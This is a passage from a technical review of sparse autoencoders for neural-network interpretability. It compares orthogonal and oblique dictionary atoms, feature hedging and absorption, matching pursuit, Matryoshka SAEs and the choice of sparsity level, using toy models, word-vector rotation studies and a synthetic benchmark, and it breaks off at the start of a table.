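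Overlap between siblings may do little harm. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* groups SAE latents into families with one general parent and several specific children. On astronomy abstracts, a child fired with its parent roughly 7 to 12 times as often as with another child, depending on the SAE. On computer science abstracts, the ratio was only about 1.2 to 3.5. Part of the difference comes from the method itself, which builds families from latents that fire with a parent.

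Any conditional orthogonality in the dictionary has to come from training, because matching pursuit does not enforce it. After each step, the residual is orthogonal to the atom just chosen, but the next atom need not be. In the example above, the encoder chose Christmas right after December, and their cosine is 0.6.

To test whether training produces it, the researchers built a tree of 20 concepts with known directions. It has 11 parents, three of which have three children each. A child can be present only with its parent, and never with a sibling. They varied the cosine between directions on the same level and kept different levels nearly orthogonal:

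| Cosine within a level | ReLU and BatchTopK | Matryoshka | Matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Children absorb their parents | Sometimes avoids absorption, but pushes siblings past a right angle | Recovers directions and codes exactly |
| 0.3 | Absorption, with some of the overlap within levels | Inconsistent, misses the overlap | Recovers directions and codes exactly |
| 0.6 | Some of the overlap within levels | Misses the overlap | Keeps the hierarchy and part of the overlap |
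| 0.9 | Some overlap among children | Poor | Keeps the hierarchy, loses the overlap |

Matching pursuit clearly succeeds here at moderate angles, but the limits of a one-step encoder can't explain why the other SAEs fail. The data have 20 directions in 20 dimensions, so a suitable linear encoder could recover every feature exactly. The stopping rule may explain part of the difference. The other SAEs had to match a target of 1.36 active latents per input, while matching pursuit continued until the residual was small or no new latents appeared, so it gained less by absorbing a parent into a child. Siblings also never occur together in the tree, so the test leaves out the inputs where matching pursuit has the most trouble with oblique atoms.

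### Handwriting, images and stories

Costa and colleagues compared matching pursuit with four standard SAEs on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With 1,000 atoms, matching pursuit reconstructed the images better than the standard SAEs at every sparsity level they tried. With ten active latents, its reconstructions kept improving as the dictionary grew, while those of the standard SAEs levelled off.

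The matching pursuit atoms with the largest average coefficients look like whole digits, and the encoder tends to select them early. The atoms it uses most often look like pen strokes and correct the details. In one example, two atoms reproduced the overall shape of a zero with a stroke inside it, and the rest refined the outline.

The measure of overlap was the Babel function, which is the largest total of absolute cosines between one atom and any $r$ others. The matching pursuit dictionary had more overlap than the standard ones, but the atoms it used together on an image had less. For the standard SAEs, more overlap in the dictionary went with more overlap among the atoms in use. The low overlap among the atoms matching pursuit used is partly due to the algorithm, because once it has subtracted an atom, a near-duplicate has a reading near zero and is unlikely to be chosen next. The result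 shows that an SAE can keep similar atoms without using them together, but it doesn't show that the similar atoms match real features.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* reports the same pattern for activations from four image models, CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT. The dictionaries had 25 times as many atoms as the activations had dimensions, and the training images came from ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labelled photographs. Matching pursuit explained more variance than the standard SAEs at similar sparsity on all four models. The cosines between atoms were concentrated near zero in the standard dictionaries, as one would expect if a one-step encoder favours nearly orthogonal atoms, and were more widely spread in the matching pursuit dictionaries.

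The researchers also trained SAEs on CLIP's vectors for about 100,000 images and 500,000 captions, with five latents active for each input. Most latents in the standard SAEs responded almost only to images or almost only to captions, while many matching pursuit latents responded to both. The researchers suggest that matching pursuit's first steps remove what is specific to images or to text and leave the shared meaning for later steps. That is plausible, but a latent can fit what remains of both kinds of input without representing a shared concept.

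The evidence from language models is more limited, coming from a four-layer model with about a million parameters trained on simple children's stories. With 100 active latents, matching pursuit again learned a more oblique dictionary, and the atoms it used together were less similar. Its reconstruction error kept falling when the researchers allowed more active latents than in training, while the error of a TopK SAE rose sharply. This flexibility is useful because nobody knows how many features are active on a token. Matching pursuit is slower, however, because 100 steps require 100 passes over the dictionary, while a standard encoder needs one.

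An SAE can reconstruct activations better without learning better atoms, and matching pursuit has recovered known features poorly in other synthetic tests. *From Flat to Hierarchical* presents its SAE as a tool for hierarchical concepts rather than a generally better design, and warns that greedy choices can go wrong when the concepts have no clear levels.

### Every encoder assumes a geometry

An SAE that leaves the angles free still makes assumptions about the concepts it can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that the encoder's nonlinearity determines the shape of the region in which a latent can fire, and therefore which concepts a single latent can isolate. ReLU latents fire on one side of a flat boundary, as do JumpReLU latents, which are set to zero below a learned threshold. Both designs assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from all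 the others. In a TopK SAE, only the k largest latents fire on each input, so the region in which a latent fires depends mainly on the activation's direction. TopK also assumes that every concept needs the same number of latents.

Suppose a third direction, "winter", lies in the same plane as December and Christmas, exactly halfway between them and about 27° from each, and every input contains only one of the three. A ReLU latent can fire for every winter input and never for the others only if the weakest winter input is more than 89% as strong as the strongest December or Christmas input. Otherwise, any flat boundary that includes all the winter inputs also includes some of the others. A TopK encoder that keeps one latent per input can identify all three correctly at any strength by selecting the closest direction. Oblique atoms are therefore harder for some encoders to detect than for others,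 even when the dictionary is perfect.

Hindupur and colleagues tested the idea on clusters of points in a plane, using the F1 score, which is 1 when a latent fires on every point of a cluster and on nothing else. For a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1. For a cluster closer to the origin that no line could separate, none scored above about 0.5. TopK latents had similar, fairly low scores on both clusters.

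In another test, five concepts occupied between 6 and 126 of 128 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a concept's variance only when its number of active latents exceeded the concept's dimension. The six-dimensional concept needed eight active latents. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for the larger concepts and mostly avoided the problem.

Their own design, SpaDE, compares each input with a set of learned points and activates the latents whose points are nearest. It had latents with an F1 score of 1 for both kinds of cluster. On DINOv2 activations for ten classes of photographs, its best latents were also more specific to a single class than those of the other SAEs. But SpaDE has its own assumption, that distance separates the concepts, and Hindupur and colleagues don't claim it is the best choice in general. They studied only concepts that exclude one another, so their tests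 don't cover inputs that contain both December and Christmas, where overlap between the two directions matters most.

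## The case that width and sparsity level matter more than angle

The arguments for orthogonal and for oblique atoms both assume that an SAE has enough latents and can use enough of them at once. If either assumption fails, the SAE can learn the wrong atoms even when every true direction is orthogonal and nothing restricts the angles. David Chanin and several co-authors argue this in a series of papers. In their experiments, the wrong atoms result from correlated codes, because an SAE with too few latents, or too few active at once, can reduce its reconstruction error by blending features that tend to occur together.

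### One latent for two features

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) begins with the smallest possible case, an SAE with one latent and data with two orthogonal features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each of strength 1. Ideally the latent would represent only $f_1$, the more common feature. If it also mixes in some of $f_2$, the paper calls this feature hedging.

Suppose $f_1$ occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with $f_2$ on 10%, and $f_2$ never occurs alone. Let the latent use one unit-length direction $l$ as both encoder direction and atom (a "tied" SAE), with no biases. Its expected error is

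$$E\|x - (l^T x)\,l\|^2 = E\|x\|^2 - l^T M l, \qquad M = E[xx^T] = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The best $l$ is the eigenvector of $M$ with the largest eigenvalue, which is about (0.96, 0.29). Its error is 0.070, compared with 0.100 for a latent that represents $f_1$ perfectly. An L1 penalty with a weight of 0.1 hardly moves this minimum. If the two frequencies are swapped, so that the features occur together on 30% of inputs, the best direction is (0.76, 0.65), almost halfway between them. In factor analysis, this mistake corresponds to extracting too few factors.

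The off-diagonal entries of $M$ measure how often the features occur together, which is not the same as how strongly they correlate. Without a bias, even independent features would mix. Real SAEs have a decoder bias, and a rough calculation shows what difference it makes. Suppose the latent fires at a constant strength whenever $f_1$ is present and never otherwise. The best bias is then the average input without $f_1$, and the atom points along the difference between the two averages,

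$$E[x \mid f_1 \text{ present}] - E[x \mid f_1 \text{ absent}] = f_1 + (q_1 - q_0)\,f_2,$$

where $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the frequencies of $f_2$ with and without $f_1$. The toy experiments cover four cases, with $f_1$ present on 25% of inputs:

| Relation between the features | $q_1$ | $q_0$ | Expected share of $f_2$ | One latent | Enough latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | $f_1$ only | Features recovered |
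| Hierarchical | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Positive share of $f_2$ | Absorption |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Positive share, if the L1 penalty is weak | Features recovered |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Negative share | Features recovered |

In the independent case, the SAE's bias contained $f_2$ with a weight of 0.2, as the calculation predicts. In the hierarchical case, the share of $f_2$ was about a quarter of the share of $f_1$, slightly more than 0.2, presumably because the latent also fires more strongly when $f_2$ is present.

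A stronger L1 penalty helps in the positively correlated case, because a latent with some $f_2$ in its encoder direction can fire on $f_2$ alone, and the penalty discourages this extra firing. Chanin and colleagues report that raising the L1 weight from 0.001 to 0.1 gave the correct feature here. By the calculation above, the atom should still contain a small share of $f_2$, so the penalty may only partly remove the mixing. A stronger penalty doesn't help in the hierarchical or negatively correlated case, where mixing doesn't make the latent fire more often.

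### What a second latent changes

With two latents, the SAE recovered both features perfectly in the positively and negatively correlated cases, even with the weak L1 penalty and no orthogonality constraint. Correlated codes therefore don't prevent an SAE from finding orthogonal features, provided each feature has a latent and the SAE can activate enough latents.

An SAE can merge hierarchical features even when they are orthogonal. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with four latents on four orthogonal features. It recovered all four when they were independent. When one feature (the child) could occur only with another (the parent), the parent's latent kept the correct atom but stopped firing when the child was present, and the child's atom became the sum of the two features. This is absorption, as in the border collie example. Merging helps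 less when the features are only correlated, because the child sometimes occurs alone and the merged atom can't reconstruct it exactly.

Hedging and absorption both produce blended atoms, but for different reasons. Reconstruction error causes hedging, which affects features that have no latent of their own. Hedging changes the encoder direction and the atom in much the same way. Absorption affects features that do have a latent, and changes the parent's encoder but not its atom. It is caused by the sparsity constraint. Widening an SAE reduces hedging but adds latents for special cases, which can absorb the general ones.

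*A is for Absorption* traces one example through Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma-2-2B. One latent in layer 3 fires on most words that start with S and detects them with an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", which has its own latent. The "short" latent's atom has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations). This is about a fifth of the first latent's cosine, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the direction.

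The researchers then turned off individual latents while the model spelled "short". Turning off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After they removed the probe direction from that latent's atom, turning it off no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore relied on the S information in the "short" latent, which someone watching only the "starts with S" latent would have missed. A rule against similar atoms might easily allow a cosine as small as 0.12.

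To measure absorption on a larger scale, the researchers looked for words that the probe classified correctly but the main first-letter latents missed. They counted a word only if one other latent clearly had the largest effect on the spelling and its atom had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe. This rule misses cases in which the main latent fires weakly or the effect is spread across several latents, so the counts are probably too low. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider SAEs and at lower L0.

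### The Matryoshka trade-off

A Matryoshka SAE reduces absorption because each of its nested groups, the first $m_1$ latents, the first $m_2$ and so on, has to reconstruct the input without the rest. With a weight $\beta_m$ for each level, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \beta_m\left(\|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S_m\right) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $S_m$ is their sparsity penalty. Standard versions set every $\beta_m$ to 1. Suppose the "dog" latent is in the first group and the "border collie" latent is not. If "dog" doesn't fire for border collies, the first group reconstructs them badly, and the loss rises.

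But the first group is itself a narrow SAE, so it hedges. Chanin and colleagues show this with a first group of one latent, and data with one parent feature and three children, each present on 15% of the inputs that contain the parent. When only the first group's loss trained the latent, its encoder direction gained positive components of all three children. When that loss had no weight, absorption gave it negative components. With a weight of $\beta = 0.25$, the two errors nearly cancelled, and the SAE was close to perfect.

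But no single weight works for every feature. When the three children had frequencies of 2%, 20% and 50%, the best weight was about 0.17, and the parent latent still showed slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging with the most common. On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers trained SAEs with five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents. SAEs that weighted each level at 0.75 times the next larger level did better than both a standard Matryoshka SAE and an ordinary SAE on several benchmarks, including one that tests how well single latents detect concepts. Spurious correlation removal instead improved with higher weights on the inner levels, and the researchers could not explain why.

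The nested loss can also affect how much detail survives. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for something else, the replacement of several child atoms by one parent atom. In their model, $k$ children are active at once, and each child's direction is the parent direction plus an orthogonal remainder of length $\alpha$. If each active latent costs $\lambda$, coding all the children costs $k\lambda$, while coding only the parent costs $\lambda + \alpha^2 k$. The parent alone is cheaper when

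$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

If Matryoshka training fixes one atom on the parent, using a latent for each remainder lowers the penalized loss only when $\lambda < \alpha^2$. This threshold is lower, so specific detail is lost at a smaller penalty. Trained TopK SAEs reproduced the basic crossover to within one active latent in 12 of 16 synthetic settings. The Matryoshka threshold also assumes that the inner atom matches the parent.

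### How narrow are real SAEs?

Hedging matters in practice only if language models have more features than SAEs have latents, and there is good evidence that they do. Leask and colleagues inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones and found that some carried information the smaller SAE lacked. Almost any two features in a language model are probably somewhat correlated too, so the conditions for hedging are common.

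Chanin and colleagues estimate its size with a measure called hedging degree. They train an SAE, make a copy with 64 additional latents, and continue training both versions on the same text. If the old latents contained parts of the features that the new latents now represent, those parts should move out of the old atoms. The measure is

$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\|P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i\| - \|P_{\text{random}}\,\delta_i\|\Big).$$

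Here $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two versions of old atom $i$, $P_{\text{new}}$ projects it onto the span of the 64 new atoms, and $P_{\text{random}}$ projects it onto the span of 64 random directions. The comparison uses atoms rather than encoder directions because absorption should leave the parent's atom unchanged.

The experiments covered SAE widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, mainly on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with Llama-3.2-1B as a second model. Hedging degree was much higher in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as width increased but never reached zero. Very low L0 also raised it somewhat in BatchTopK SAEs, but width had a far larger effect.

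Hedging degree probably falls with width partly because of how it is measured. Adding 64 latents increases a dictionary of 128 atoms by half, but a dictionary of 65,536 by only 0.1%. Most old latents in the larger dictionary have little to do with any of the new ones, so the average would fall even if every affected latent hedged as much as before. Random directions are also a weak baseline, because learned atoms tend to lie where activations vary most, and further training may move old atoms in the same directions without any hedging. The toy models therefore give stronger evidence for the mechanism than hedging degree gives for its size in language models.

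One case looks convincing, though. When the researchers added one latent to an SAE with 8,192, the new latent learned to fire on CSS scripts in web pages. Among the old latents, one for "rel", an HTML attribute that often introduces a CSS file, lost the largest component of the new latent's direction. This kind of relation between a general feature and a more specific one should cause hedging.

### Too few active latents

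A wide SAE can have a latent for every feature but be unable to activate them all on one input. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso study this with five orthogonal features, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. One feature, $f_0$, correlates with each of the other four, which are otherwise uncorrelated.

An SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 recovered every feature. When the researchers set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution, the SAE moved away from it. The atoms for the other four features each gained a component of $f_0$, which was positive when $f_0$ correlated with those features at 0.4 and negative when it correlated at −0.4. These four atoms gained no components of each other, and there was no mixing at zero correlation. Lowering L0 further made the mixing worse, and below 1.7 the atoms hardly resembled the true features.

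The negative components are a particular problem in language, where most topics rarely occur together. A latent for French poetry could contain a small negative component of "Harry Potter". Adding that latent to a model's activations might push them in a direction that represents nothing in the model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest this is one reason steering with SAE latents often gives disappointing results.

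To see why the correct solution is unstable, take the positively correlated pair from the single-latent experiments. On 20% of inputs only $f_1$ is present, on 7.5% only $f_2$, and on 5% both. A tied SAE without biases has a latent for each feature but can activate only one per input. The correct atoms miss one feature whenever both are present, for an expected error of 0.05. If the second atom turns by an angle $\varphi$ towards $f_1$, the error becomes

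$$0.075\,\sin^2\varphi + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\varphi).$$

For a small turn, the first term grows with $\varphi^2$ while the second falls in proportion to $\varphi$, so a small enough turn always reduces the error. The best angle is about 27°, which halves the error to 0.025.

Their general theorem, which covers any number of orthogonal features with one latent for each, also compares a first-order decrease in error with a second-order increase. If inputs sometimes have more active features than the SAE can represent, turning one active latent slightly towards a missing feature reduces the expected error. The correct dictionary is then not a local minimum, so training will not settle there from any starting point.

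The theorem doesn't explain the negative components. It assumes an SAE without biases, and features always have positive strengths, so it always derives a turn towards the missing feature. Even independent features would give a turn of about 17° in my example, but the trained SAEs didn't mix features at zero correlation and mixed them with a negative sign at negative correlation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that correlation determines the sign of the term in their proof, but that term is a product of two positive strengths. The decoder bias is a more likely explanation, because it can account for how often a feature goes missing on average. That leaves only the difference between inputs where another latent fires and inputs where it doesn't, as in the single-latent case.

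A larger toy model has 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. At the correct L0, the SAE again found every feature. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, but the SAE's mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary when it was also limited to five active latents on average. So anyone who compares SAEs by reconstruction at a fixed low L0, as many papers do, would choose the wrong dictionary over the true one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) also found in *SynthSAEBench* that stronger correlations between features raised explained variance while slightly reducing how accurately latents detected them.

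Too high an L0 also caused problems, but many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18. An SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training recovered the features, while one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 kept many latents that mixed features.

### Finding L0 from the angles between atoms

In a language model nobody knows the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose to estimate it from the dictionary itself, using the mean absolute cosine between atoms. For $h$ atoms,

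$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|.$$

When several atoms contain some of the same feature, the measured overlap between atoms should rise. In the 50-feature model, this overlap was lowest at the true L0 for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. With only 25 latents, it was lowest at an L0 of about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features active at once. The atoms still mixed features, because the SAE was too narrow and hedged. The correct L0 therefore depends on the width, and setting it correctly doesn't make up for missing latents.

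On language models, they trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents and compared $c_{\text{dec}}$ with performance on over 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a classifier can detect a concept from a few latents. For layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply at low L0 but was almost flat across a wide range of higher values. Probing worked best near the bend in the curve, at an L0 of about 200. The result for Llama-3.2-1B was similar, with a clearer minimum in $c_{\text{dec}}$. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the minimum was at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. Most public SAEs with a listed L0 have an L0 below 100.

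The probing results matter because they don't depend on any assumption about angles, but they don't establish one correct L0 for all purposes. In *A is for Absorption*, the Gemma Scope latents for first letters had the best F1 scores at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Higher L0 made these latents miss fewer words but fire more often on wrong ones. The researchers warn against reading an optimal L0 from these results, which vary from letter to letter. In *Sparse but Wrong*, which used different SAEs and tasks, some latents seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200 and others seemed worse, so different latents may need different levels of sparsity.

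### If the true directions are oblique

The proof behind $c_{\text{dec}}$ assumes that the true features are orthogonal. The correct dictionary then scores zero, and mixing one extra feature into two or more atoms can only raise the score. This guarantee doesn't hold for oblique features. Suppose two features have a cosine of 0.3 and rarely occur together. If training with a low L0 adds −0.3 times the first feature to the second atom, the two atoms become orthogonal. The score for this pair falls to zero, even though the second atom is now wrong.

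An L0 that is too high could lower the score in another way. The orthogonal dictionary for December and Christmas gave false codes, but it reconstructed every input as long as it could use an extra latent for Christmas. An SAE that can activate more latents than it needs could therefore have atoms closer to orthogonal than the true features. The lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$ would then be at an L0 above the true one.

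Neither problem invalidates the metric. If a network gives acute angles to features that occur together, as in the constructive interference that Prieto and colleagues found, positive mixing at low L0 makes those angles even smaller, so the score would still rise when L0 is too low. A few oblique features also have little effect on the metric, because it averages over all pairs. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, random directions have a mean absolute cosine of about 0.017. If each of 32,768 atoms had ten true neighbours at a cosine of 0.6, the average would rise by only about 0.0002. Low L0 can shift the average much more because it affects nearly every latent. Large clusters of moderately similar features would be a greater concern. If each atom had a cosine of 0.1 with 5% of the others, the average would rise by about a quarter.

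Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the metric with overlapping features by putting the 50 features into 40 dimensions. The metric's minimum stayed roughly at the true L0. But the overlaps were random and unrelated to which features occurred together, so the test doesn't cover the case that matters for oblique atoms. They recommend using the metric mainly to rule out values of L0 that are clearly too low, and combining it with probing where possible.

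*Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* proposes top-AFA, another method of choosing L0 that makes a similar assumption. It chooses the number of active latents on each input by matching the length of the code to the length of the activation. The two lengths are equal when the atoms are orthogonal. For an input with 0.9 of December and 0.9 of Christmas, the activation has length 1.61 but the correct code has length 1.27, so top-AFA would tend to activate latents for features that aren't there.

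### Would an orthogonality penalty remove the mixing?

Mixing makes atoms overlap, so a penalty on overlap could reduce it, but how well depends on what caused the mixing. In hedging, the feature that leaks into an atom has no atom of its own, so there may be no similar pair to penalise. For example, the latent at (0.96, 0.29) is the only one in its SAE. If several latents each contained a 0.29 share of the same missing feature, the cosine between any two would be 0.29² ≈ 0.08. That is lower than the average nearest-neighbour cosine in OrtSAE's dictionaries, so the penalty would have little effect on this overlap.

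When L0 is too low, the leaking feature usually does have an atom, so a penalty can act on the overlap. In the earlier example of two features that the SAE could represent only one at a time, without a penalty, the second atom turned 27° towards the first feature. If the atoms must be exactly orthogonal, the error is lowest (0.041, compared with 0.05 for the correct atoms) when both atoms turn by 10° in the same direction. The constraint reduces the mixing, but both atoms are still wrong even though $c_{\text{dec}}$ is zero. After training with such a penalty, a low $c_{\text{dec}}$ is therefore no longer good evidence that L0 is right.

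*MetaSAEs* (2026) uses a more selective penalty, which applies to atoms that a second SAE can rebuild from a few parts. This comes closer to penalizing blends directly, but it might still miss a pair like the one above, since neither of two orthogonal atoms is a combination of the other.

An angle penalty is better able to reduce absorption, because a merged atom can have a large cosine with its parent. This fits the results for OrtSAE, which had less than half the absorption of a plain BatchTopK SAE. But better atoms don't guarantee that latents fire correctly. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that an SAE can learn an atom in the right direction while its latent almost never gets into the TopK. The paper found a correlation of 0.66 between how well an atom matched a feature and how specific the effect was when its latent was switched off, so a close match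 is evidence of a specific effect but far from a guarantee of one.

The published tests of orthogonality penalties on language models provide little evidence about hedging or low L0. Korznikov and colleagues reported most of their results at an L0 of 70, and Jin and colleagues compared OrtSAE with other designs at 60 to 120, all well below the 200 or so that *Sparse but Wrong* recommends for Gemma-2-2B. The penalty could reduce absorption at those settings and still leave much of the mixing between features. A researcher could test this more directly in the toy models by training the 50-feature SAE at an L0 of 5 with and without the penalty and comparing the atoms with the true features, but nobody seems to have published that experiment.

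## What direct comparisons and tests with known features show

The closest published comparison of orthogonal and oblique atoms on the same data dates from 2017, before the SAEs in the last few sections. Three researchers at KAIST applied factor rotation to word vectors, the lists of numbers that language software used to represent words before large language models. More recent tests mostly use synthetic data, in which the researcher chooses the features and can check the atoms against them.

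### Rotating word vectors

Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, trained 300-dimensional vectors for about 306,000 words on English Wikipedia. They treated the table of vectors as a loading matrix, with words as the tests and dimensions as the factors. Each word vector is a weighted sum of 300 unit-length directions, and an oblique rotation allows those directions to lie at any angle to one another. The study therefore compares orthogonal and oblique *atoms*, although its dictionary has no more atoms than the space has dimensions.

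If $\lambda_{ij}$ is the coefficient of word $i$ on direction $j$, the rotation minimises

$$(1-\kappa)\sum_i\sum_{j\neq l}\lambda_{ij}^2\lambda_{il}^2 \;+\; \kappa\sum_j\sum_{i\neq l}\lambda_{ij}^2\lambda_{lj}^2.$$

The first term is large when a word has several large coefficients, and the second is large when many words have large coefficients on one direction. Park and colleagues used four values of $\kappa$, from 0 (quartimax) to 1 (factor parsimony), and applied both an orthogonal and an oblique rotation at each value.

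To measure interpretability, they took the five words with the highest coefficients on a direction and added an "intruder", a word with a low coefficient there and a high one elsewhere. The score is the intruder's average distance from the five words, divided by the average distance among the five. A computer calculated all of this from the vectors, without human raters. For skip-gram, one of their two kinds of word vector, the results were:

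| Criterion | Interpretability, orthogonal | Interpretability, oblique | Better end of each axis, orthogonal | Better end of each axis, oblique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quartimax | 1.479 | 1.385 | 2.045 | 1.997 |
| Varimax | 1.477 | 1.398 | 2.004 | 2.022 |
| Parsimax | 1.596 | 1.386 | 2.442 | 1.993 |
| Factor parsimony | 1.300 | 1.145 | 1.384 | 1.171 |

The orthogonal rotation scored higher for every criterion. The unrotated vectors scored 1.258. But the coefficients can be negative, so each direction has two ends, and the main score uses only the positive end. When Park and colleagues used whichever end had the larger coefficients, the gap almost disappeared for quartimax and reversed for varimax, while orthogonal directions kept a clear advantage for parsimax and factor parsimony.

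Oblique rotation predicted human ratings of word similarity better, with a rank correlation of 0.422 compared with 0.374. Orthogonal rotation leaves the correlation at 0.374 because it preserves the angles between word vectors. I think the oblique gain is more likely to come from how the words are compared than from better directions, because factor parsimony, which had the least interpretable directions, gained nearly as much as the other oblique rotations (0.417). Comparing words by their oblique coefficients ignores the overlap between the directions. This amounts to stretching and squeezing the space, which may have happened to suit the ratings.

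The interpretability score is no better as a measure of recovery. In the lopsided solution for the six tests, the mathematical tests have false loadings of 0.54 on the first factor. The verbal tests still have the three highest loadings on that factor, and the mathematical tests have the three highest on the second. This wrong solution would therefore get the maximum on a score based on the top few items. The two columns may also be based on different distances, since an oblique rotation changes the distances between the rotated vectors.

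The results also depend heavily on the choice of score. *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017), a study of Russian word vectors, scores direction $k$ by $\sum_{i,j} W_{ik}W_{jk}\,(W_i \cdot W_j)$, which is high if words with similar coefficients on that direction also have similar vectors. Summed over all directions, this score is $\sum_{i,j}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2$, which is the same for every orthogonal rotation. By this measure, no orthogonal rotation can make the directions more interpretable on average.

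Later work on rotating language-model activations tested whether the neurons themselves are special axes. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched each neuron in one model with the most similar axis in another. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small, but the original axes did better in all 12 pairs of models. An optimised rotation gave a higher correlation than either. All of these rotations were orthogonal, so the study didn't test whether oblique axes would match better.

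### A benchmark with 16,384 known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to test SAEs on data that is large and fairly realistic but has known features. It places 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. To decide which features are present in an input, the program draws a normally distributed number for each feature and switches the feature on if its number exceeds a threshold. The correlation matrix of these numbers is

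$$R = FF^T + \Delta,$$

where $F$ is a random table with 25 columns and the diagonal matrix $\Delta$ brings every variance to 1. This is an orthogonal factor model, used here to produce correlated codes.

About two thirds of the features also belong to a hierarchy of 128 trees. A child feature can be present only when its parent is, and siblings never appear together. Inputs contain 34 features on average. The SAEs deliberately have fewer latents (4,096) than there are features, so some hedging is unavoidable.

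Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka SAEs had the best atoms and detected features most accurately, with a peak F1 score of about 0.88, but they reconstructed the data poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs performed similarly and ranked in the middle. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their atoms one after another, reconstructed the data best, but their atoms and feature detection were poor.

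Linear probes trained with the correct labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. A probe takes one inner product and compares it with a threshold, as a ReLU latent does. So a one-step encoder could detect the features well at this level of overlap between directions, and the SAEs' lower scores must have a cause other than the use of a one-step encoder. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because each probe's threshold was chosen to maximise its F1, while a latent counted as firing whenever its coefficient was above zero.

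Stronger correlations between features had only a small effect on detection, but the correlations were weak. With the default settings, the typical correlation between two of the normal variables is about 0.05. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the scale of $F$ to 2.5 times its default, but their program shrinks $F$ whenever a variance in $\Delta$ would become too small. By their formula, this should start at about 1.3 times the default, so the typical correlation never gets much above 0.08, whereas Hirose and Yamamoto's factors correlated at 0.6. The strong dependence in SynthSAEBench comes from the hierarchy, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the hierarchy and the overlap between directions hide most of the effect of the other correlations.

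They also varied the overlap by using between 256 and 1,536 dimensions. With fewer dimensions, the features' directions overlap more, and most SAEs explained less of the variance. Matching pursuit explained more, but its atoms and its detection of features got worse. It apparently used accidental overlaps to fit the data with the wrong atoms.

This is a setback for the proposal to use matching pursuit for hierarchical concepts. Parent and child concepts in SynthSAEBench have nearly orthogonal directions, as that proposal requires, and matching pursuit had exactly recovered a tree of 20 such concepts. But in that smaller test the SAE had enough latents for every concept and could stop when little was left to explain, whereas in SynthSAEBench it had too few latents and always took the same number of steps.

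SynthSAEBench can't settle whether atoms should be oblique, because the angles between its feature directions don't depend on which features occur together. The program draws the directions at random and then adjusts them to be as close to orthogonal as the space allows. In the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained, by contrast, words that occurred together often ended up with similar directions.

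The average feature in the benchmark has an absolute cosine of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. The corresponding average was about 0.35 for atoms in the BatchTopK SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B for the OrtSAE study. If Gemma's features were arranged as in the benchmark, most of that overlap would be an error, and it would be right to use a penalty to remove it. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this arrangement as an assumption and list the lack of more complex geometry among the benchmark's limitations.

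### The right width and L0, and still the wrong atoms

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on OrtSAE, tested SAEs on data with uncorrelated codes in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as features and switched each one on independently, with an average of 20 present per input. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so their width and sparsity matched the data. A feature counted as recovered if some atom had a cosine above 0.8 with it.

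| SAE | Recovered, all features equally common | Recovered, some features much rarer |
|---|---|---|
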